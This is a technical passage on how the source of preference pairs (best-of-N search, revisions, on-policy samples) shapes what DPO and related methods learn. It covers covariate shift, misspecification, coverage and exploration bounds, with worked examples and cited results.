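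Repeated rounds of best-of-$N$ search and training can make a rare answer common. Suppose $N=16$ and the policy initially gives the best answer to a prompt 1 time in 10,000. If the policy learned the whole search distribution in each round, that rate would rise to 0.16% after one round, 2.5% after two, 34% after three and 99.9% after four. But a dataset usually contains only one winner per prompt, so the rare answer would most likely not appear for that prompt in the first round. The policy could then move towards it only by learning something similar from other prompts.

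The divergence reported from real training is also far below the ceilings, though the figures are probably averages per token. Rao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on best-of-N pairs and measured its divergence from the reference model on 500 MATH problems. It rose steadily from 0.0031 at $N=2$ to 0.0071 at $N=16$, a factor of 2.3, while the ceiling for one round rises from 0.19 to 1.84 nats. If the figures are per-token averages, a 300-token answer would accumulate about 0.9 nats at $N=2$ and 2.1 at $N=16$. The total at $N=16$ is comparable to the ceiling, but the total at $N=2$ is well above it, and several rounds of training would have to account for the excess.

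## When the source of the pairs changes what the model learns

Moving the search far from the policy does not by itself necessarily change what DPO finally learns. Under covariate shift, the inputs in the data change but the rule that labels them stays the same. Such a shift can increase the number of examples needed without changing the final result of training. This holds if the labels follow the true preferences, the model can represent those preferences exactly, and the data cover all answers. Pipelines that train on search results can violate any of these conditions.

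### Why the source can be harmless

In preference tuning, the input is a prompt with two answers, and the label records which answer won. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, accordingly split the process behind the data into a distribution of prompts, a distribution of answers and a distribution of labels. Search changes the distribution of answers. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of prompts and answer pairs, $p^*$ the true probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$, and $p_\pi=\sigma(\hat r_1-\hat r_2)$ the probability that the policy's implicit rewards give to the same event. With unlimited data, the DPO loss is

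$$\mathcal{L}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[-p^*\log p_\pi-(1-p^*)\log(1-p_\pi)\big]$$

If $y_1$ wins 73% of the time in a given pair, the loss on that pair is 0.583 at $p_\pi=0.73$, 0.693 at 0.5 and 0.699 at 0.9. The excess over the lowest value is the KL divergence between the true and predicted label distributions, which is zero only when the two probabilities agree. The best prediction for a pair therefore depends only on the true probability $p^*$, not on how often the pair occurs.

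If one policy makes the best prediction on every pair, it has the lowest possible average loss under any $\mu$, because reweighting the pairs cannot give another policy a lower loss. If the true preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with reward $r^*$, the optimum of the penalised reinforcement learning objective is such a policy, since its implicit rewards differ by exactly $r^*_1-r^*_2$. Other policies may predict the same labels on the pairs in the data but differ elsewhere, so the data must also cover the answers that matter.

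Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, makes this argument input by input for likelihood models in general and credits it to Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Shimodaira also proved that, given enough data, no weighting of the examples beats plain maximum likelihood in this case. DPO is a maximum likelihood method because its loss is the negative log-probability of the observed labels.

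That result left open whether plain maximum likelihood still works well with limited data, and whether some cleverer algorithm could beat it. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, answered both questions for a broad class of models. With $n$ training examples from a source $S$, the excess loss on a target distribution $T$ is of the order of

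$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\big)}{n}$$

and no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The matrix $\mathcal{I}_S$ is the Fisher information, which measures how much a typical source example reveals about each parameter. $\mathcal{I}_T$ measures how much each parameter matters on the target.

For example, suppose a reward has one parameter for accuracy and one for tone, and no pair differs in both. In the target distribution, a tenth of the pairs differ in accuracy and a tenth in tone. Training on pairs with the same proportions gives a trace of 2. If a search returns pairs of which a tenth differ in accuracy but only a hundredth in tone, the reward to be learned is the same, but the trace rises to $1+10=11$. Training then needs 5.5 times as many pairs for the same error, because so few of the pairs differ in tone.

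The theorem requires the number of examples to exceed a threshold, and its main form assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, which isn't true of neural networks. Still, it gives a clear reason not to correct every mismatch. Kim and colleagues reach a similar view informally, arguing that uncertainty about prompts and answers shrinks as developers collect more data, while disagreement and error in the labels persist.

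### When the model cannot fit every preference

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the true preferences. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show what DPO does then. If the data contain $n_{ab}$ comparisons between answers $a$ and $b$, training selects the policy that minimises

$$\sum_{a,b}n_{ab}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*_{ab}\,\|\,p_{\pi,ab}\big)$$

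When one policy can bring every term to zero, the counts don't matter. Otherwise, reducing errors on some pairs means leaving errors on others, and the counts determine which errors remain.

Their example has one prompt and three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so B is the best answer. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta=0$, where each answer has a probability of one third. Raising $\theta$ makes A more likely and B less likely, and no value of $\theta$ makes both more likely than C. The table compares the true reward gaps with those the policy can express.

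| Comparison | True reward gap | Implicit reward gap | Value of $\beta\theta$ that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | −1 | $2\beta\theta$ | −0.5 |
| A minus C | 1 | $\beta\theta$ | 1 |
| B minus C | 2 | $-\beta\theta$ | −2 |

The comparisons of B with A and with C both call for a negative $\theta$. The comparison of A with C calls for a positive one, since A really is better than C and the policy can express this only by raising A at B's expense. At $\theta=0$, the slope of the loss with respect to $\beta\theta$ is

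$$0.462\,n_{AB}+0.381\,n_{BC}-0.231\,n_{AC}$$

The loss is convex, so this slope determines the direction of learning. Training moves towards A, the wrong answer, whenever $n_{AC}>2\,n_{AB}+1.65\,n_{BC}$.

With equal counts and $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy gives B a probability of 98.6%, and the average reward rises from 2 to 2.97. When A and C are compared ten times as often as each of the other two pairs, B's probability falls from 33% to 0.03%, and the average reward drops slightly, to 1.98. Neither noise nor missing answers can explain the reversal, because every label in both datasets follows the true preferences, the supply of labels is unlimited, and all three comparisons occur.

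The example also shows how the source of the answers affects what the model learns. Suppose both answers in a pair come independently from a source that returns B with probability $b$ and the other two answers equally often. The direction reverses when $b$ is below about 12%. The policy's own samples, with $b$ at one third, lead to the right answer. So does taking the best and worst of eight samples, because most of those pairs compare B with C. The reversal in this example therefore comes from using a source that seldom produces the best answer, and using a search that finds it is safe. A source's distance from the policy is a poor guide to whether the direction will reverse.

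How far this applies to a language model with billions of parameters is disputed. Gopalan and colleagues point out that there are vastly more combinations of prompts and answers than parameters, so the model can't represent most conceivable rewards. Ge and colleagues argue that large models are expressive enough to be approximately well specified. Counting parameters can't settle this, since human preferences are far from arbitrary and a model may need to represent only a small part of the space of rewards. But a larger model is no better at fitting preferences that form a cycle, like those of the three people described earlier, who split two to one on every comparison. If the data contain equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting scores are all the same. If the data lack comparisons of the third answer with the first, the scores fit the data perfectly but predict that the first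 beats the third 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%.

Training a separate reward model offers partial protection. In the three-answer example, an accurate reward model would make reinforcement learning lower $\theta$ regardless of the pair counts, because lowering $\theta$ raises the average reward. But the reward model may be misspecified too. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply Shimodaira's analysis to this case. The reward model that best fits pairs from the initial policy is generally not the one that best fits pairs from a later policy, even with unlimited data. They see this as a cause of overoptimisation, in which the reward model's scores keep rising while people find the answers no better.

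Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which changes the loss by adding an extra variable to the implicit reward of each answer in the data. A penalty confines these variables to changes in reward that would not alter the reinforcement learning update near the reference model. In the example, the variables for A and B must be equal, while the one for C is free. The policy can then account for A's lead over C without lowering B, and the optimum is $\beta\theta=-0.5$ whatever the counts. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in many subjects. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. This result fits the theory, but the comparison varied only the loss and kept the pairs fixed, so it doesn't show how much of DPO's shortfall came from the mix of pairs.

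### When the source decides the label

Covariate shift requires that two given answers receive the same label wherever they came from. The loop that samples 8 answers and pairs the best with the worst meets this requirement, because the label depends only on the judge's scores for the two texts. (The higher-scoring answer is always chosen, so no finite gap in implicit reward fits these labels exactly.) A refinement pipeline that always marks the revision as chosen violates the requirement, because the label would be reversed if the same two texts appeared with their roles swapped.

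The effect of such labels follows from a short calculation. Suppose the chosen answer comes from a distribution $q_w$ and the rejected answer, independently, from $q_l$. Texts $y_1$ and $y_2$ occur with $y_1$ as the chosen one at a rate of $q_w(y_1)\,q_l(y_2)$, and with $y_2$ as the chosen one at a rate of $q_w(y_2)\,q_l(y_1)$. Among all pairs of these two texts, $y_1$ therefore wins with probability

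$$\frac{q_w(y_1)\,q_l(y_2)}{q_w(y_1)\,q_l(y_2)+q_w(y_2)\,q_l(y_1)}=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{q_w(y_1)}{q_l(y_1)}-\log\frac{q_w(y_2)}{q_l(y_2)}\right)$$

This is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula, with $\log(q_w/q_l)$ as the reward. A policy that can fit it has $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ equal to that reward plus a constant, and so

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{q_w(y\mid x)}{q_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

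Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove the same formula differently, by setting the derivative of the loss with respect to the policy to zero. They also show that this policy solves the penalised reinforcement learning objective with $\log(q_w/q_l)$ in place of the reward. An answer's quality affects the result only by changing how often the answer appears as the preferred or the rejected one. If accurate answers are more common among revisions than among drafts, training rewards accuracy, but it equally rewards anything else that distinguishes revisions from drafts.

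If the rejected answers come from the reference model and $\beta=1$, the optimum is $q_w$, and the policy learns to reproduce the search. With a smaller $\beta$, the exponent $1/\beta$ makes the policy overshoot the search. Suppose each chosen answer is the best of 16 samples and each rejected answer is a separate plain sample, with the labels fixed in advance. The density ratio is about $16F^{15}$, where $F$ is the answer's percentile, and at $\beta=0.1$ the formula raises it to the tenth power. The result is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}F^{150}$, which is the distribution of the best of 151 samples. Its divergence from the reference model can reach 4.0 nats, compared with 1.84 for the search.

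Filtering the pairs only partly solves the problem. Suppose a judge whose verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry model compares each revision with its rival, and the pipeline drops the pair if the revision loses. The same counting gives an effective reward of $r^*+\log(q_w/q_l)$. The filter adds the true reward, but answers still gain reward for looking like revisions. If the pipeline instead keeps those pairs and swaps their labels, the second term disappears and we return to the harmless case.

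### A habit that training can exaggerate

Suppose 60% of revisions and 30% of drafts have a stylistic habit, such as opening with a correction, as the revised answer about pens did, and that nothing else distinguishes the two. The odds of the habit are 1.5 among revisions and 0.43 among drafts, a ratio of 3.5. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds by $3.5^{10}\approx276{,}000$. If the reference model shows the habit in 30% of its answers, as the drafts do, the optimal policy omits it about once in 118,000 answers, even though 40% of the revisions it learned from lacked it.

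A judge indifferent to the habit would prefer each of two otherwise equal answers half the time, and the policy would then learn nothing about the habit from the same data. With the filter described above, the habit could spread even if the judge slightly penalized it. A penalty of 0.5 in true reward would only reduce the habit's effective advantage from $\log 3.5\approx1.25$ to 0.75.

Real training stops well short of this optimum. To reach it, the log-odds of the habit would have to rise by 12.5 nats, and practical runs take few, small steps. Pan and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$, a peak learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ and two passes over the data. Only some of the pairs bear on the habit. With independent draws, both answers have it or both lack it in 46% of pairs, only the chosen answer has it in 42%, and only the rejected answer has it in 12%. Training on the last group makes the habit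 less likely, which partly offsets the effect of the 42%, so the net increase is smaller than the number of differing pairs suggests.

Revisions usually differ from drafts in several ways, which slows the change further. If better arithmetic has already put the chosen answer's implicit reward well ahead of the rejected answer's, DPO gives the pair little weight, so the habit in that pair has little effect.

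Stopping early is only a partial safeguard, because moving a third of the distance in log-odds is enough to take the habit from 30% to 97% of answers. The formula also isn't a strict upper limit when the dataset is finite. Most long texts appear only once in the data, either as the preferred answer or as the rejected one, so a sufficiently flexible model can keep lowering its training loss by widening the gaps between the two without limit.

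Replacing the rejected answers during training has a much larger effect on the end point. If they always come from the current policy while the distribution of chosen answers stays fixed, $q_l$ in the formula becomes $\pi$ itself. The formula then balances at

$$\pi\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,\beta/(1+\beta)}\;q_w^{\,1/(1+\beta)}$$

At $\beta=0.1$ this is close to $q_w$, and the habit settles at 57% instead of nearly 100%. As the policy picks up the habit, the rejected answers show it too, so the advantage disappears. Pan and colleagues analyse the gradient of the same arrangement and find that, for small $\beta$, training nearly reduces to imitating the chosen answers, with a weak pull towards the reference model. When they compared the two methods on two datasets, the trained models scored within two percentage points of each other on all five benchmarks.

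### When a revision depends on its draft

The derivation multiplies $q_w$ by $q_l$, which is valid only if the two answers in a pair are independent. A revision isn't independent of its draft, because the reviser reads the draft and usually keeps much of it. Let $J(a,b)$ be the rate at which $a$ appears as the revision of $b$. When $a$ and $b$ are paired, the log-odds that $a$ wins are $\log J(a,b)-\log J(b,a)$, which in general can't be computed from how often each text appears as a winner and as a loser overall.

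If the habit is the only feature that matters, the effective odds ratio is the number of pairs in which only the chosen answer has the habit, divided by the number in which only the rejected answer has it. In each row of the table, 60% of revisions and 30% of drafts have the habit.

| How revisions relate to drafts | Only the revision has it | Only the draft has it | Odds ratio | Factor at $\beta=0.1$ |
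|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviser removes the habit from every draft that has it | 60% | 30% | 2 | 1,024 |
| Revision and draft are independent | 42% | 12% | 3.5 | 276,000 |
| The reviser never removes the habit | 30% | 0% | unlimited | unlimited |

A reviser that never removes the habit may be the most natural case, and it gives the least favourable result, because whenever the two answers in a pair differ in the habit, the preferred answer is the one that has it. Dependence between draft and revision can also be useful. If revisions keep the length, tone and layout of their drafts, those features cancel within each pair, however common they are overall. This is a reason to prefer revisions that change only what was wrong. SPAR's developers tested the effect of irrelevant differences on synthetic data.

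Dependent pairs may also not fit any consistent reward. DPO can fit them exactly only if, for every pair of texts $a$ and $b$, $\log J(a,b)-\log J(b,a)$ equals a score for $a$ minus a score for $b$. Suppose a reviser mostly turns lists into tables, tables into paragraphs, and paragraphs into lists. Labels fixed by source then form a cycle, which no such scores can fit. The reward model is therefore misspecified, and the result of training depends on how often each kind of draft occurs.

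### Which answers would be ideal to reject

One can also run the formula backwards, starting from the policy one wants and asking which rejected answers would produce it. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, do this for the case in which the chosen answers come from the reference model. They call the normalised ratio between the probabilities of two policies the Differential Information Distribution, since it describes what one policy would have to learn to become the other. To reach a target policy $\pi^*$, the rejected answers should come from

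$$q_l(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

The rejected answers should differ from the reference model's in the direction opposite to the target, but only slightly when $\beta$ is small. If the reference model answers correctly 30% of the time and the target is 90%, the odds of a correct answer must rise by a factor of 21. At $\beta=0.1$, the odds for the rejected answers should be lower than the reference model's by a factor of only $21^{0.1}\approx1.36$, so 24% of them should be correct. Always pairing a correct chosen answer with a wrong rejected one would set a far more extreme target.

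The proposal makes strong assumptions: that the labels depend only on the source, the two answers are independent, the data cover every possible answer, and training reaches the exact optimum. Won and colleagues justify taking the chosen answers from the reference model by noting that developers often train that model to imitate them first. The formula also requires the probabilities of the target policy, which nobody has before training. Won and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the formula as a conceptual target, which they suggest developers might approximate in stages with help from strong teacher models.

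Their test used a toy problem with 32 possible answers in which all the distributions were known. They built the rejected distribution from the formula and found that DPO came closer to the target than four alternative losses did. This confirms the algebra in a setting designed to satisfy its assumptions, but the test doesn't show whether developers can come close enough to the ideal distribution in a real model to benefit.

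In search pipelines, the chosen answers don't come from the reference model. For an arbitrary source of chosen answers, the same algebra gives $q_l\propto q_w\,(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi^*)^{\beta}$. If the aim is to reproduce the search, so that $\pi^*=q_w$, the ideal rejected answers follow $q_w^{\,1-\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,\beta}$. At $\beta=0.1$ they would closely resemble search results, and 57% of them would have the habit found in 60% of the chosen ones. The usual practice is to pair a revision with an ordinary draft, which is very different from this ideal.

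In short training runs, however, the choice of rejected answers seems to matter less than the formula suggests. Pan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on public answers ranked by a reward model and measured how often a grader preferred its answers, correcting for length. Replacing the rejected answers with worse ones, while keeping the chosen answers fixed, raised this rate by 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points. Improving the chosen answers, while keeping the quality gap about the same, raised it by 7.1 to 8.7 points. The formula alone can't explain this difference, because halving an answer's frequency among the rejected answers has the same effect as doubling its frequency among the chosen ones. The reward model's scores decided which answers were labeled chosen or rejected, so these trials don't test what happens when every revision is automatically labeled as chosen.

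## Which answers the training pairs must cover

Preference pairs can leave out two kinds of answer that matter, here called missing errors and missing solutions. Missing errors are mistakes that the policy often makes but no pair contains, so the loss doesn't directly discourage them. Missing solutions are good answers that the policy almost never writes, so pairs sampled from it don't include them.

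A fixed dataset from another model tends to lack the errors that the policy makes. Plain samples from the policy include those errors but tend to lack solutions. Search can supply the solutions but may lose some of the errors. The theorems that favour on-policy data mostly concern missing errors, while those that favour exploration concern missing solutions.

### Global and local coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, asked how well the data must cover the answers that a trained policy might give. They assume that the pairs come from the reference model. Global coverage then requires a single constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ such that, for every policy $\pi$,

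$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\mathrm{glo}}$$

Local coverage requires such a limit only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

Global coverage must hold for every policy, including one that always gives the same answer, so each possible answer must have a probability of at least $1/C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ under the reference model. A language model formally meets this condition, but with $10^{1000}$ possible answers of 200 tokens, at least one must have a probability of $10^{-1000}$ or less. $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is therefore at least $10^{1000}$, which makes any guarantee that scales with it worthless.

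Without global coverage, DPO can fail badly. In the example from Zeng and colleagues, a third answer gained probability unnoticed, but this relied on driving a rejected answer's probability to zero. Song and colleagues show that this can also happen with finite rewards and an almost perfect fit. Suppose the reference model produces only $y_1$ and $y_2$, and the policy's implicit reward is too low by the same small amount $\delta$ on both. Their probabilities then sum to $e^{-\delta/\beta}$, and the rest goes to $y_3$. At $\beta=0.1$, an error of 0.01 gives $y_3$ 9.5% of the probability, and an error of 0.1 gives it 63%. This doesn't change the DPO loss, which depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, and that difference is correct. Since the reference model never produces $y_3$, the KL divergence is infinite and the penalised objective is $-\infty$.

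In a real model the divergence is large but finite. If the reference model gives $y_3$ once in a million answers, a policy that puts 63% probability on it has a divergence of about 8 nats, which is a penalty of 0.8 units of reward at $\beta=0.1$. If $y_3$ is a string of nonsense with probability $10^{-100}$, the divergence is about 145 nats and the penalty is 14 units. The counterexample is therefore most alarming for answers far outside anything the reference model would write.

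Online reinforcement learning needs only local coverage because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own answers, so any probability the policy puts on $y_3$ adds to the penalty. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the trained policy can gain at most $2R'$ in reward over the reference model, so training won't favor a policy with a larger penalty than that. Its divergence is therefore at most $2R'/\beta$, which is 20 nats for $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. The formula for the optimal policy also implies that no answer becomes more than $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as likely. This limit is weak, but it doesn't grow with the number of possible answers. It depends on bounded scores, which developers can enforce by clipping, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no such bound.

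With global coverage, DPO's shortfall is at most on the order of $C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of its implicit reward on the reference model's answers. The guarantee for reinforcement learning has the same form but uses the local constant instead of the global one.

Search changes the denominator of these ratios. If each pair consists of the best and worst of 8 samples, an answer of median quality appears in the pairs a sixteenth as often as in unselected samples. Such pairs can therefore cover both extremes well but provide little information about ordinary answers.

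### A KL penalty on fresh answers

Song and colleagues propose Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) as a remedy. Each training step computes the usual DPO loss on stored pairs. It also samples new answers from the policy and uses them to compute a penalty for drifting from the reference model. HyPO needs neither labels for the new answers nor a reward model.

Song and colleagues tested HyPO on summarisation with two Pythia models and on general chat with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They ran each summarisation configuration three times and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries.

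| Model and measure | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, win rate | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Pythia 1.4B, KL from reference (nats) | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B, win rate | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B, KL from reference (nats) | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3 8B, length-corrected chat win rate | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Llama-3 8B, MT-Bench score out of 10 | 7.75 | 8.09 |

The fall in KL is much larger than the variation between runs. The gain in win rate for the smaller Pythia model is less certain because the standard deviation was about 2.5 points for each method. Llama-3 scored 8.10 on MT-Bench before training, so HyPO preserved its score, while DPO lowered it. On summarisation, HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

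These trials used ordinary preference datasets, so they don't show how HyPO would work on search results. The extra term also can't correct a mistake that the policy inherited from the reference model. If both write "120 euros" equally often, that answer adds nothing to the KL penalty.

### Errors that no pair contains

Xie and colleagues motivate their tree-search method with two theorems about such inherited errors. In the theorems, a prompt has one best answer and $n$ worse ones. Each round, a sampler draws two different answers, and the best answer wins whenever it is drawn. Training continues until the DPO loss is zero on every pair drawn so far. Zero loss only requires the rejected answers' probabilities to fall to zero, as in the example from Zeng and colleagues.

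In Theorem 3.1, a fixed sampler draws a certain bad answer with probability at most $\varepsilon$, while the policy gives that answer a probability of at least $c$. After $M$ rounds, with probability at least $1-2\varepsilon M$, some policy has zero loss but gives the best answer a probability of at most $1-c$.

For example, suppose a policy answers the question about pens with 20 euros 20% of the time, 120 euros 30% of the time and 24 euros 50% of the time. The dataset compares only the answers 20 and 120. Training to zero loss eliminates 120, but the loss is zero whether the resulting policy splits its answers evenly between 20 and 24 or gives 24 about 71% of the time. The 71% results from dividing the probability of 120 between 20 and 24 in proportion to their original probabilities. If the sampler has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing 24 each time, there is at least a 96% chance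 that 20 rounds of pairs never include it.

The theorem shows that a bad solution exists, but training may not reach it. If each answer had its own adjustable score, a DPO step would raise the score for 20, lower the score for 120 by the same amount and leave the score for 24 unchanged. After the first two scores had each moved by 2, the probabilities would be 73% for 20, 2% for 120 and 25% for 24. The probability of 24, the unseen error, would have halved even though 24 appeared in no pair. In a neural network the answers share parameters, so the probability of 24 may fall faster than this or may rise, depending on which of the other answers 24 resembles.

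In Theorem 3.2, the latest policy samples the answers. Once an answer loses, its probability is zero and the policy never samples it again, so every round eliminates another bad answer. After more than $n+1$ rounds, the best answer has probability 1. In the example, two rounds are enough.

The theorem assumes that training reaches zero loss, but real training stops well short of that. Xie and colleagues warn that this can lead to a cycle in which a mediocre answer loses to a better one in one round and recovers by beating a worse one in the next. The guarantee also requires about as many rounds as there are bad answers, which is an astronomical number when the answers are whole texts.

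### What tree search and refinement leave out

Theorem 3.2 also assumes that both answers are plain samples from the latest policy, while Xie and colleagues' algorithm takes them from a tree search. At any one prefix, the search covers the policy's errors well, because the policy itself proposes the candidate steps. But the search mostly extends promising prefixes. Suppose the policy makes a mistake in 20% of its steps. By the eighth step, 79% of its own prefixes contain a mistake. A search that kept only correct steps would reach that step only with correct prefixes, so its pairs would never show how the policy goes wrong after a mistake. The actual search visits some faulty prefixes, so it loses only part of this information.

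The theorems therefore support collecting new pairs from the updated policy each round, but they don't support tree search over plain sampling. Xie and colleagues come closer to supporting tree search in their discussion of the proofs, where they conclude that it would be better to sample one answer from the optimal policy and the other from the current policy. Nobody has the optimal policy, but a search can stand in for it.

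Refined pairs nearly have this form. The revision takes the place of the optimal answer, and the rejected draft is usually a plain sample from the policy. Each of the policy's errors therefore appears among the rejected answers about as often as the policy makes it, so the data is not missing these errors at the start of a round. The policy can still develop new errors as it changes, and these stay out of the data until the next round. As described earlier, labelling every revision as chosen also means that training rewards whatever distinguishes revisions from drafts.

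### Good answers that the policy never samples

Plain sampling has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a rare answer that the penalised objective favours. Suppose the reference model gives one answer with a probability of 1 in 10 million, and its reward is 1 unit higher than that of the usual answer. At $\beta=0.05$, the optimal policy multiplies its odds by $e^{20}$ and gives it 98% of the time. But a developer who samples pairs from the reference model needs about 3.5 million of them for an even chance of seeing the answer once, and until it appears, nothing in the data favours it.

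Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024; a different Xie) turned this into a lower bound in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*. They study online DPO, in which the current policy writes both answers in one new pair each round. For any $\beta$ below 0.087, there is a problem with only two answers in which, with constant probability, every policy in the first $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds falls at least 1/8 short of the optimum. That is about 6 rounds at $\beta=0.05$ and about 134,000 at $\beta=0.01$. The same argument also applies to offline and iterative DPO.

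This lower bound is consistent with Theorem 3.2, which guarantees success within a few rounds when there are only two answers, because the two results draw pairs differently. Theorem 3.2 requires the two answers in a pair to differ, so when only two exist, the first pair must contain the best one. This in effect assumes that the policy will find the missing solution. In the lower bound, the two answers are drawn independently, and both draws usually return the common answer.

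Other forms of preference tuning have the same problem. Nash preference optimisation treats alignment as a game in which a policy tries to win comparisons against any opponent. Because it needs no hidden scores, it can handle preferences that form a cycle. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) constructed a case in which INPO, an iterative method that samples from its own latest policy, needs on the order of $e^{1/(4\beta)}$ samples. At $\beta=0.01$, it has at least a 90% chance of making no real progress until about 1.8 billion samples.

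Neither bound is useful at the common DPO setting of $\beta=0.1$, because the online DPO bound doesn't apply and the INPO bound is less than one sample. Worst cases are also a poor guide to typical ones. Nan and colleagues ran INPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with $\beta=0.0025$. At that setting, the bound allows failure even after more than $10^{41}$ samples, but the model's win rate on a chat benchmark rose from 34.8% to 53.7% in three rounds, with 480,000 sampled answers. The model could evidently already produce many better answers.

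Both teams propose ways to explore deliberately. XPO, the method of Xie, Foster and colleagues, adds a term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of ordinary answers from the reference model, leaving more probability for unusual ones. This removes the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$. Nan and colleagues use a separate sampling policy to look for answers on which the current policy and some alternative still disagree, given the pairs collected so far. They also add a term that keeps each new policy near the previous one.

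In experiments, the practical version of this method scored 52.0% at INPO's default settings, slightly below INPO. With steps eight times as large and a smaller $\beta$, it reached 58.3%, while INPO dropped to 30.2%. The advantage may therefore come as much from stability as from exploration.

These lower bounds are the theoretical case for search, but the case is stronger for some searches than others. Best-of-N only chooses among plain samples, so it needs as many samples as plain sampling does to find a rare answer. Tree search can do better if its value estimates identify promising prefixes, as can refinement if the critique points towards the solution. Neither theorem covers these searches, so how well they find missing solutions has to be measured in experiments.

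### How coverage changes during training

In results from 2026, training itself can improve or destroy coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes answers by their features instead of their exact wording. Its coverage constant $C$ compares how much each feature varies under the target policy with how much it varies under the sampler. If the target reads the price correctly half the time and the sampler does so once in 200 times, the constant for that feature is about 50, however unlikely any particular wording is. The training pairs therefore need to show the relevant differences, but they don't have to contain every good answer.

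Kim and colleagues prove that if each batch is large enough compared with $C$, on-policy DPO moves to a policy with better coverage, whose samples then make the next update more accurate. To bring the parameters within $\varepsilon$ of their target, training on samples from the initial policy alone needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs. On-policy DPO needs about

$$\max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

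where $R$ limits how far the parameters can be from those of the initial policy. With $C=1{,}000$, $R=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, and ignoring constants and some logarithms, this is 250,000 pairs instead of 10 million.

The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that a simple linear policy can represent the target. It also doesn't remove the exploration problem. If a feature appears in half of the target's answers but only one in 10 million of the initial policy's, $C$ is 2.5 million, and the first batch must be at least on that order. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues propose taking half the samples from the policy and half from a fixed set of answers designed to make every feature measurable. In their linear setting, two rounds are then enough. Designing such a set requires knowing the features and considering all possible answers, which nobody can do for a language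 model. Search results are a plausible substitute, but developers choose them for quality, and good answers may not vary in the features the policy is most uncertain about.

Sampling from the policy can also make coverage worse. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analyse REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind many reinforcement learning methods for language models, and measure coverage by the average number of samples needed to obtain a best answer. In one construction, the initial policy gives the best answer at least once in 6 samples. During training the average reward rises steadily, but the best answer becomes exponentially rare, and recovering it takes exponentially many steps. This happens even with exact gradients, and even with a KL penalty towards the initial model.

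REINFORCE can make the best answer less likely because it gives common answers larger updates. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 17%, a second answer has a reward of 0.95 and a probability of 63%, and a bad answer has a reward of 0 and a probability of 20%. After one gradient step of size 1, the second answer's probability rises to 67% and the best answer's falls to 16.8%, even though the average reward increases from 0.77 to 0.80.

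Huang and colleagues show that repeatedly resetting the reference model to the latest policy, with a strong penalty, prevents this collapse. Kim and colleagues advise against such resets, because repeated rounds make the policy concentrate on the highest-scoring answer. Huang and colleagues aim for the highest reward, while Kim and colleagues aim for the optimum of the original penalised objective, which keeps some variety. Huang and colleagues' theorem is about reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that iterative DPO loses coverage in the same way.

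### What reweighting cannot recover

Importance weights can't supply answers that the source of the data never gives. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, studied this limit for systems that learn from logs, such as recommenders. If $\pi_0$ is the policy that produced the logs, the usual estimate of a new policy's reward is

$$\hat R(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i$$

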